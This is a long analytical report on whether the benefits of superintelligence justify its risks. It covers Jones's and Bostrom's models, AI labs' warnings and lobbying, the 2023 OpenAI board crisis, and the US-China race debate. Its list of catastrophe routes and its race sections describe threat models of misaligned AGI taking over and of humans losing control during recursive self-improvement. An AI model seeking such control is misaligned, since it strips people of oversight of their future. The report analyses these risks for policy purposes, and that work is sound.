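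American incomes per person have grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, so growth of 10 per cent a year would be extraordinary. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden 2024) mentions a tentative estimate of a 30 per cent chance that growth will exceed 30 per cent a year for at least a decade before 2100.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. If people don't take it, the economy keeps growing at 2 per cent a year. If they take it and survive, they get either 10 per cent growth or unlimited income at once. He also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

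| Coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Unlimited income | Unlimited income and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2, unlimited income justifies only half as much risk here as in the simple gamble, because people would get richer even without AI. On Jones's figures, ordinary growth would eventually provide about half the benefit.

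Longer life makes such a large difference because the benefit of extra years isn't capped the way the benefit of extra money is. A second century of healthy life may be about as good as the first, whereas a second fortune adds very little. In the simple gamble with a coefficient of 2, living one-sixth longer at today's income would be worth as much as unlimited money, and living twice as long would justify a 50 per cent risk.

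Amodei's promise of cures is therefore a much better reason to take risks than Altman's promise of falling prices. In Jones's model, with a coefficient of 2 or 3, wealth alone wouldn't justify even a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the bottom of Amodei's old range. If AI also doubled life expectancy, the benefits would justify a 25 per cent risk, the top of that range.

### Bostrom's surgical patient

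Nick Bostrom took the argument about longer life much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, because we will all die eventually.

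His basic calculation counts only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at an average of about 1,400 more years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, launching gives people more years on average if

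(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The limit is lower if superintelligence brings smaller gains. For example, it falls to 33 per cent if people would have 60 years left instead of 40.

In a less extreme example, someone has 40 years left to live and could have 400 instead. A 10 per cent chance of 400 years is worth 40 years on average, so if they care only about the number of years, they should accept up to a 90 per cent risk of dying immediately.

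Hardly anyone would take that bet. Bostrom says that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. One reason is that people care more about the next few decades than about the distant future. If they value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, his formula lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 90 per cent to about 41 per cent in my 400-year example, and from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent in his.

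Another problem is that the calculation treats people as interchangeable. Bostrom notes that we could replace the probability of extinction with the share of people who would die. In the 400-year example, it would then be acceptable to kill almost 90 per cent of people so that the rest could live ten times as long. Most people would call that mass murder. Accepting a gamble for oneself is quite different from sacrificing others, but the average years of life can be the same in both cases.

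The figures also cover only the risk of death. Bostrom points out that humans might survive a misaligned superintelligence, so the acceptable chance of building one could be even higher. But if the survivors had permanently lost control of their future, that would still be a catastrophe as this report defines it, and their lives could be terrible.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch superintelligence, since people could wait for safety research to make it less dangerous. Waiting a year is worthwhile if the risk falls enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

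If the risk is 50 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5 per cent of people die in that year, but only half of them would have gained from an immediate launch, so the loss from waiting is about 1.25 points and the delay is clearly worthwhile. At a risk of 20 per cent, the gain and the loss from waiting are both about 2 points, so there is little reason to wait any longer.

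These are some of his results when future years count as much as present ones, from a web version of the paper:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
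| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best delay is usually shorter than ten years, because a short wait is enough if safety research is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. But the remaining risk can still be frightening. When research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is once it has fallen to about 19 per cent.

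Bostrom then considers the possibility that safety research will speed up once researchers have an AGI to study. He recommends moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 20 per cent and research cuts it by 10 per cent a year until AGI arrives. He finds that if people could choose the pace, they should get AGI immediately, study it for 1.3 years and then launch it.

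This result depends on figures he made up for illustration. He assumes that research cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, then at 25 per cent a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. The pauses he recommends most often are 3.6 months and 1.3 years, which is when the two fast periods end. Those answers would change if the burst of progress came later or not at all. Anthropic relies on a similar claim when it says safety researchers need frontier models, but nobody knows how much researchers could reduce the risk from an AGI in its first few months.

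Bostrom also considers tests that reveal how dangerous a system is. With such tests, it is better to decide in advance how to respond to the results than to set a launch date. This works only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails a test.

At least one founder of a frontier lab has considered his argument. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in *Import AI 445* soon after the paper came out (Clark, 2026), under a heading that said superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". Summarising the argument doesn't mean he agrees with it.

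### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom says that about 170,000 people die every day, or around 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have saved them all, anyone who wants to delay it should take those deaths seriously.

But his model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. To give people an average of 40 years left, he assumes that each person has the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying every year. In reality, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Most people alive now are fairly young and would survive a delay of a year or two.

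This changes how much safety research has to achieve. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and a successful launch would give people 1,400 years. To justify a year's delay, the risk would have to fall by at least this much:

| Assumption | Necessary fall in the risk |
|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die each year, as in Bostrom's model | 2.2 points |
| 0.75% of people die each year, as now | 0.6 points |
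| Future generations count, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year (an invented figure) | 0.1 points |

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research at the right time could greatly reduce the risk. If two years cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5, the delay would save, on average, about 400 million people now alive, while about 125 million would die during it. So someone who shares Amodei's view of safety research should want to wait, even if they care only about people alive today. Someone who thinks the time would be wasted might want to go ahead.

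A pause could be wasted, and Bostrom lists many ways it might backfire. Developers might carry on in secret or in less careful countries, a government might move the work into its military, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He is most sympathetic to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic still promises something close to this, but a lead of a few months doesn't leave much time for that work.

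### Future people

The last row of the table is different because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If their lives count, a year's delay matters far less than even a small change in the chance that humanity survives. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for this reason. His 2026 paper deliberately leaves future generations out, and he says the paper doesn't support any policy by itself.

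Even someone who cares mainly about the future might not want to delay superintelligence forever, because it could help prevent other disasters, such as an engineered pandemic. McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all the other dangers, and to raise it if the danger from AI is comparatively low.

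When Jones gives the future more weight, the risk worth taking for unlimited income falls from 7.1 per cent to 3.1 per cent, assuming a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 per cent to 91 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too.

I think this result depends on an unrealistic assumption in Jones's model, that people who turn down AI keep today's death rate forever. If ordinary medicine could halve the death rate a century later, AI would bring that gain forward by only a hundred years, which would hardly justify risking the whole future. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay AI until nobody can make it any safer.

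Bostrom could reply that voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who will live thousands of years from now. That is true, but most people also care about more than their own remaining years. Many want their grandchildren to have children, or want the things they love to outlast them.

### Could less dangerous AI bring the same benefits?

Some of the benefits of powerful AI may be available without taking the full risk, a possibility that both calculations leave out. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists, and nobody thinks it could take over the world. If specialised tools like this could produce most of the cures, the risk of building a superintelligence would be much harder to justify.

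Safer technology would almost eliminate the case for taking the risk to gain wealth. With a coefficient of 2, people it had already made ten times richer should accept only a 1.4 per cent risk to get unlimited income. The case for longer life would remain stronger. If specialised tools doubled a person's remaining life from 40 to 80 years, and superintelligence could extend it to 400, a calculation that counted only years of life would still justify a risk of up to 80 per cent.

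But people who have more time left also lose less by waiting. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing could push back the best launch date considerably. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 50 per cent. The best pause after AGI arrives grows from 1.3 years to about 6 if the death rate has already fallen to that of a healthy 20-year-old.

He doubts that weaker AI would cut the death rate quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach patients around the world. Amodei's point about biology supports him. If its problems are too complicated for people to solve alone, tools that still rely on people to ask the right questions may not be enough. Nobody knows how much specialised AI could achieve, but developers who cite cures as their reason for building AGI should explain why specialised AI couldn't produce them.

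### Who would benefit, and who agreed?

The calculations so far assume that everyone shares the benefits, which isn't guaranteed. Altman himself has warned about most people ending up worse off, and the abstract of *Machines of Loving Grace* says a fair distribution would take deliberate effort. If only one person in ten got ten times today's income and everyone else's income stayed the same, then with a coefficient of 2, someone who didn't know which group they would be in should accept a risk of 1.5 per cent instead of 13. Someone who knew they would gain nothing shouldn't accept any risk.

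People also differ in how long they can wait for superintelligence. An 85-year-old with cancer may have little to lose from an early launch and no chance of seeing a later, safer one, while a healthy ten-year-old can wait for decades. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that a society that gives priority to the worst off should hurry more.

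Their actual wishes may differ, though. Häggström, who at 58 is older than most people alive, has criticised Bostrom's paper and calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom accepts that an old person may prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but thinks young people's concern for their parents may offset this.

People can also easily misjudge what others would accept. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up no more than a month of their last year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value their lives, but it is also a reason to be cautious about risking those lives on their behalf.

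The comparison with surgery fails most clearly on consent. A surgeon normally needs the patient's permission, and one patient's operation doesn't put everyone else at risk. An AI company that launches a dangerous superintelligence would endanger the whole world, including people who had refused to accept the risk.

Supporters of going ahead reply that banning superintelligence would also impose a choice on everyone, including dying patients who might gladly take the risk. But that is a reason to settle the question through a fair public process, such as the elections Häggström proposed, rather than leave it to whoever can build the technology first.

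Amodei writes that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would allow more time for public debate. This would give people some influence over what companies do with AI, which is different from a say in whether they should build superintelligence at all.

### How much abundance does one company add?

Even if abundance justifies a large risk, it doesn't follow that any particular company should join the race. If several labs can build AGI, most of the cures will arrive whether or not that company takes part, so it can claim credit only for making them arrive sooner.

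If a new lab brings AGI forward by three months, it could save at most about 15 million people at today's death rate, or 0.2 per cent of the world's population. If the extra competition raises the risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points, then on average people alive now lose more than they gain, even if we ignore future generations. If the lab brings AGI forward by a full year, the limit on the added risk is about 0.75 percentage points.

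A founder could reply that their company also makes AGI safer, but that is the safety-minded leader argument again, and it doesn't depend on whether the company brings the cures sooner.

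## 2023 to 2025: public warnings, doubts about sincerity, and China as the rival

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and eventually more than 30,000 other people signed it, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not.

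All three did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The statement, published on 30 May, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many of the leading experts who signed were independent of the industry.

The letter asked the labs to do something specific. The heads of the three leading labs didn't sign it, but they did sign the statement, which didn't ask anyone to do anything. That looks bad, but some people who were at least as worried also disliked the letter. Zvi thinks the labs are racing towards disaster, yet in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he still calls the letter a mistake.

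No leading lab announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5. Google merged its two AI groups that month to move faster, and Anthropic raised $450 million in May. Musk had registered a new company, X.AI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and launched it publicly in July. He may have thought he had to compete if nobody stopped, but he was asking his rivals to wait while he prepared to catch up.

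OpenAI's leaders asked for rules that would bind all AI developers. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Later that month he, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international agency to oversee superintelligence.

### Hype, regulation or distraction?

Critics offered three cynical explanations for the warnings. Some thought they were advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Others, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, thought big companies were spreading fear to win regulations that smaller rivals and open-source developers couldn't afford to follow, a tactic economists call regulatory capture. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors argued that talk of imaginary future minds distracted from the harm AI companies were already doing, for example to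 the workers who label their data.

The early record suggests that the companies didn't invent the fear. Legg, Amodei and Altman had discussed the danger before they had an AI company to promote. Many of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, most of whom don't work at frontier labs, share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Kokotajlo risked a fortune when he left OpenAI, and Coxon probably gave one up. None of these people would have had much reason to help advertise the companies.

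Leaders who sincerely feared AI could still have wanted regulation to shut out competitors, but they mostly didn't support such rules when lawmakers proposed them. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to class general-purpose models as high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

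SB 1047 would have applied mainly to the richest companies, so the leaders' opposition to it doesn't prove that they would also oppose a rule that hurt only small ones. But it is evidence against both the simple story that they were frightening politicians into regulating them and their own account that they wanted regulation and governments were slow to provide it. In May 2025, two years after asking the Senate for a licensing system, Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" for America's lead if companies needed government approval before releasing a powerful model.

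Anthropic's record is better, though mixed. It supported transparency laws in California and New York that exempt smaller companies, and both later passed. Amodei says regulation should be as surgical as possible, because heavier rules can backfire and some people who doubt the danger may be right. Zvi agrees in principle, but says Anthropic has used this argument against measures that were already surgical, including SB 1047.

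The distraction theory is harder to test, because it concerns the effect of the warnings more than their purpose. Talking about extinction could draw attention away from present harms even if the speaker is sincere. But the two concerns don't always compete, since a law that makes companies disclose how they test their models could help with both.

### Softer words and more money

The warnings mostly grew quieter in 2024 and 2025, even as the companies had more to sell, which suggests they were not advertising. Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but he came to write mainly about cures and computing power. Amodei gives a tactical reason for speaking carefully. He thinks some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that their language, which sounded like religion or science fiction, provoked a backlash.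 By 2025 politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks, although he thought the real danger was much closer.

Zvi blames the backlash mainly on people with money at stake. He also objects to Amodei calling the risk of AI systems taking over "autonomy risks", because the phrase lets readers who don't want to hear the warning miss it. Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private fits this soft wording better than the advertising theory does. But softer language would also suit a company that needs customers and investors to feel comfortable.

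The timing of warnings isn't strong evidence about their sincerity either. The leading labs have raised money so often since 2023 that almost any warning comes shortly before a share sale. Amodei, for example, called for a slower pace about six weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus, which some people might find suspicious. A warning that leads to a real slowdown would also reduce the growth that investors are paying for.

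Money is a possible motive. Quartz describes Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers as partly "a positioning statement", in which he warns about a gold rush he is helping to lead and presents Anthropic as the only company worrying out loud. In the same essay, Amodei says that all of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Their shares were worth about $40 billion at the offer price in November 2026, so they would be left with about $8 billion, or more than $1 billion each on average. Keeping the pledge would be good evidence that they don't mainly want to spend the money on themselves. They could still have other personal motives, such as power or fame, and giving the money away would let them decide which causes to support.

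Money may matter more as a constraint on the companies than as a reward for their leaders. A frontier lab needs billions of dollars to train its next model, and people who lend or invest that much expect growth. Even a chief executive who doesn't care about personal wealth has to satisfy them. OpenAI's founders had tried to limit this pressure by putting a non-profit board in charge.

### The board that dismissed Altman

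The board of OpenAI's non-profit controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of its six members dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the researchers Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

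On paper, the board had the power that the founders had wanted somebody to have, but its dismissal of Altman lasted five days. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. They included Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. According to the letter, the board had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

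It is unclear how far Altman's removal was a contest between safety and profit. The directors gave few details at the time. Emmett Shear, whom they briefly appointed to replace Altman, said they had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety or the pace of development. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other things. If she is right, safety was involved, because the board needed accurate information about those processes to oversee them.

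The employees also had mixed motives. Many admired Altman and did not know why the board had dismissed him. They were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

Whatever their reasons, the directors could dismiss the chief executive but couldn't keep the people and computers he needed. If they had refused to give way, much of OpenAI might have continued inside Microsoft, without a non-profit board. The replacement argument was unusually strong in this case because Microsoft had publicly offered to step in. Musk had told his co-founders in 2017 that their freedom to leave would protect them from a bad leader, but in 2023 the staff's freedom to leave protected the chief executive from the board.

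Employees who were worried about safety had even less power in 2024. In the summer of 2023 OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and had promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. According to *Against racing to AGI*, OpenAI reportedly broke that promise. It disbanded the team in May 2024, the same month Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

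The resignations had some effect. After Kokotajlo and others objected, OpenAI stopped threatening to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public about risks. But there is little sign that any of this slowed the technology. Leike and Sutskever still had the fears that had led them to leave OpenAI, but both went to work at other labs. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $5 billion within months.

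### From Google to China

In 2015 Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. By 2024 he and Amodei were arguing that democracies should build it before China did. OpenAI's founders had earlier mentioned other countries, as in Brockman's defunct "countries plan", but their emails were mostly about Google and one another.

Others in Silicon Valley made the change earlier. In a 2023 essay quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China, rather than the West, would dominate it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, wrote in June 2024 that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake in the race. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan with "Winning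 the Race" in its title.

With China as the rival, a company could use the replacement argument to oppose rules at home as well as to defend building AI. An American law could have slowed Google and OpenAI together, which is why Altman could fear Google and still promise to support regulation. But no American law can bind a lab in Beijing. OpenAI has used the argument this way, claiming that regulations on matters such as copyrighted training data would hurt America's prospects against China, though copyright rules are unlikely to decide which country's political system survives.

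### The case for staying ahead

Amodei makes a much better case in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine a new country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking roughly ten times as fast as other people. He calls this the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could arrive within a year or two. A government that controlled it might be able to dominate every other country.

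It might also be able to stay in power forever. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials, and many of them will refuse some orders. Amodei thinks fully autonomous weapons would remove this limit. AI could also read the world's electronic communications, produce propaganda suited to each person and advise the dictator on strategy. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is an autocracy and close to the frontier of AI, and he says the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer.

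He doesn't think stopping is an option. In his view, powerful AI is so simple to make that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company stopped, others would continue, and even if every company in the democracies stopped, the autocracies would carry on, because the technology is too valuable to give up and nobody could enforce a ban.

He proposes slowing China down instead. Advanced AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which China can't yet make well enough or in large enough quantities. If the democracies refuse to sell China chips and the machines that make them, they could gain a lead of perhaps a few years and use part of it to be careful. This is the strongest form of the argument, because it doesn't require anyone to think speed is good. It also fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader who is further ahead has more room to take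 precautions.

When ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he could support export controls after years of warnings about racing, he said that the two views didn't really conflict. He most fears a race in which the United States and China are level at every stage, because it would then be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. After the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched the performance of American models in early 2025, apparently at lower cost, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the restrictions mattered even more. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor the United States could control.

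### Problems with the argument

Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". That is an oddly certain prediction about something that has never happened, especially since he rightly asks people who expect AI to destroy us to admit that nobody can predict the future with confidence. He could be right, but to be this certain he would need evidence about what the Chinese government would accept if someone made it a serious offer.

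American companies would also have to use a few years' lead over China to make AI safer. Several companies would share that lead, and they are trying to beat one another. If they use the time to keep racing, the chip restrictions will have strengthened America's position without making AI any safer. Amodei writes that only legislation can solve this problem, so his case for keeping China behind depends on the kind of binding rules that other companies have opposed by citing China.

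It also matters what the democracies would do with their lead. According to *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, Amodei's October 2024 essay proposed that democracies secure the most powerful AI and then use it to defeat Chinese censorship, so that Chinese citizens could build a movement for democracy. That might be good for the Chinese people, but their government would see losing the race as losing power. In race models, a rival that is more afraid of losing takes more risks. Zvi agrees with Amodei about the chips but thinks such an adversarial approach makes a good outcome less likely.

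Amodei also lists democracies and AI companies among those who might seize power, though he ranks the companies fourth. He would forbid democratic governments to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. The Decoder points out that Anthropic has a defence contract worth up to $200 million and supplies Claude through Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track people down. This doesn't cross the lines Amodei has drawn, but The Decoder thinks his products could still help strengthen autocracy in the United States.

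### Is racing in a country's own interest?

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the argument from national self-interest. They define racing as acting mainly to get AGI before anyone else. A country that races avoids rules that might slow its own labs and tries to slow its competitors. Amodei proposes slowing competitors but only partly avoids rules that might slow domestic labs, so some of their criticism applies more to Aschenbrenner and the White House than to him.

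They accept for the sake of argument that AGI may come soon, and that it matters a great deal who controls it. They then start with the payoffs as a supporter of racing might see them, and change one entry at a time. Higher numbers are better for your country:

| | Neither races | Only you race | Only your rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than that | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
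| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, racing is the better choice whatever your rival does, because 4 is better than 3 and 2 is better than 0. In the bottom row, racing is the better choice only if your rival races too. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order is supposed to matter.

Lowering the payoff when both countries race doesn't change what you should do, because 1 is still better than 0. So it isn't enough to show that a race would be terrible. Even in the third row, racing is never worse than not racing, and it is better if your rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in that row, which is true only in the strict sense that it is no longer better in every case. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on the last row, where you do better if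 neither country races than if you win alone.

That could happen because cooperation is valuable or because winning is worth even less than they assume. They also mention another way to reach the same result but leave it out of the table. Human extinction may be much worse than living under a rival's domination. If racing raised the risk of extinction enough, the payoff when both race could fall below 0, and holding back would then be better even if your rival raced.

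### Why a race would be so dangerous

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean something about as bad as 100 million deaths:

- AGI with the wrong goals takes over.
- The people who control an obedient AGI use it to dominate everyone else.
- A country that fears losing the race starts a war to prevent it.
- Rapid changes weaken one institution after another until society collapses.
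- People hand more and more decisions to AI systems under competitive pressure, until they can no longer take them back.

Alignment research mainly addresses the first of these five risks. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening (an invented figure), the total risk would be about 23 per cent, and solving alignment completely would reduce it only to about 19 per cent. The real risks are probably connected, since an obedient AI is less likely to take over but easier for a person to misuse. Still, a government that thinks it can race safely once its scientists have solved alignment is ignoring the other four.

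A race could also make nuclear war more likely. Nuclear powers deter one another because each could strike back after an attack. AI might find hidden submarines and missile launchers, or direct swarms of weapons that destroy them before anyone can react. A country that feared this, even mistakenly, would be quicker to fire in a crisis. Generals who rely on AI for advice might also have less time to think.

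Many of the remedies take time that a race wouldn't allow. Legislatures have to debate laws, governments have to negotiate treaties, and institutions have to adapt. Better AI can help with some of this, but it can't quickly make two hostile governments trust each other. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

The next argument is a response to people who say that safety research needs frontier models anyway. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, and a warning is useful only if somebody is willing to stop, which a country determined to win can't easily do. Also, if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each model before a stronger one replaces it. This is a good reply to Anthropic's argument for working at the frontier, because even if researchers need strong models, they also need time to study them.

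### Would the winner really win?

People who favour racing often assume that the first country with AGI could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that country might need to be many steps ahead. A country with today's best AI couldn't conquer one whose AI is a few months older. Catching up is often easier than leading, because a follower can learn from the leader's models.

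A follower can also steal a leader's models. On a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state, most AI companies are thought to reach level two or three. If China could copy an American model soon after it was trained, the American lab would have paid for both countries' progress. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb the data centres.

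The usual reply is that recursive self-improvement would turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone could respond. But developers would also be most likely to lose control of their systems during that period, and the advantage might then go to the AI rather than to the leading country.

These doubts also complicate their case against racing. If the winner gains less, the loser has less to fear, which is a good reason not to race. But if models are easy to steal, one country's restraint won't keep dangerous AI from a reckless government for long once anyone has built it. Better security would help prevent this, whether or not a country races.

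### What else could a country do?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and that racing yourself makes a rival more likely to race. They consider two ways to discourage a rival from racing, but don't say what you should do if it is certain to race anyway.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in which countries would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first with hidden attacks or cyberattacks and as a last resort with missiles. Deterrence might delay superintelligence, but it could go badly wrong if one side mistakenly believed that the other was about to finish. It would also get harder as better software let developers train dangerous systems without enormous data centres.

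The other is cooperation, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer. Countries could agree on safety tests, share research on preventing misuse, or agree not to build AGI yet. Inspectors could check for large clusters of chips, which are hard to hide. But an agreement would also need a penalty that outweighs the benefit of cheating, and they admit that few concrete proposals for one exist. This is the weakest part of their argument, since the bottom row of the table depends on such a penalty.

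### The triple risk

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum returned to the subject in October 2026 with Matthew Rendall. They warn that the United States could lose a race it had started, that the race could cause a war, or that both countries could lose control of AI. Losing control of the technology itself has no precedent in earlier arms races.

They are less sure about war than the earlier paper might suggest. Governments may not attack a rival's data centres over something they regard as science fiction, especially if the rival has nuclear weapons. But the same disbelief would make them careless about losing control of AI. The danger of war would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. It is also greater because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. And since nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, it would be hard to tell who was ahead, and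 both sides might go to war expecting to win.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build up a lead and then "cash in" part of it for safety, much as Amodei does. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would accept defeat peacefully and the American government would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help an American dictator.

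They quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials who thought in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind in a race. Arthur Compton had taken the opposite view, that losing to Nazi Germany would be better than risking the end of humanity. People who say they are racing China to protect freedom rarely say how large a risk of extinction they would accept to win, so it isn't clear which view they would agree with.

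Their most practical proposal is for rival countries to share what they learn about alignment, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Some alignment methods also make AI more useful, so governments may not want to share everything. But sharing is a much smaller step than agreeing to stop, and it could work without such an agreement. The shared research could also reach the many other groups that want to build AGI. A 2020 study counted 72 such projects in 37 countries.

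### Is China racing to AGI?

The evidence so far suggests that the Chinese government is not making an all-out effort to build AGI before the United States. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, found no evidence of such an effort in China's public statements or its known investment. He concludes, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government treats their products as vital to national security.

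American behaviour doesn't look much like an all-out race either. The government has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if it thought the country's survival depended on staying ahead. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also pointed to the free movement of researchers and the publication of powerful models that anyone could download. During the nuclear arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union kept their bomb designs secret.

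However, some Chinese companies want to build what American companies want to build, even if their government has other priorities. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and the head of Alibaba began to talk about superintelligence in 2025. A government can also change its priorities quickly or hide a programme. The two papers against racing share two authors and rely heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading of public sources, so they are not independent of each other.

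Rotblat and his colleagues were similarly uncertain about Germany, and they had less information. An AGI programme needs large data centres, enormous amounts of electricity and chips that only a few factories can make, so spies and satellites have a good chance of noticing one. American officials could say in advance what they would expect to see if China were racing, and publish as much as they safely can about whether they see it. AI leaders who cite China could do the same, and say what they would do differently if China were not racing.

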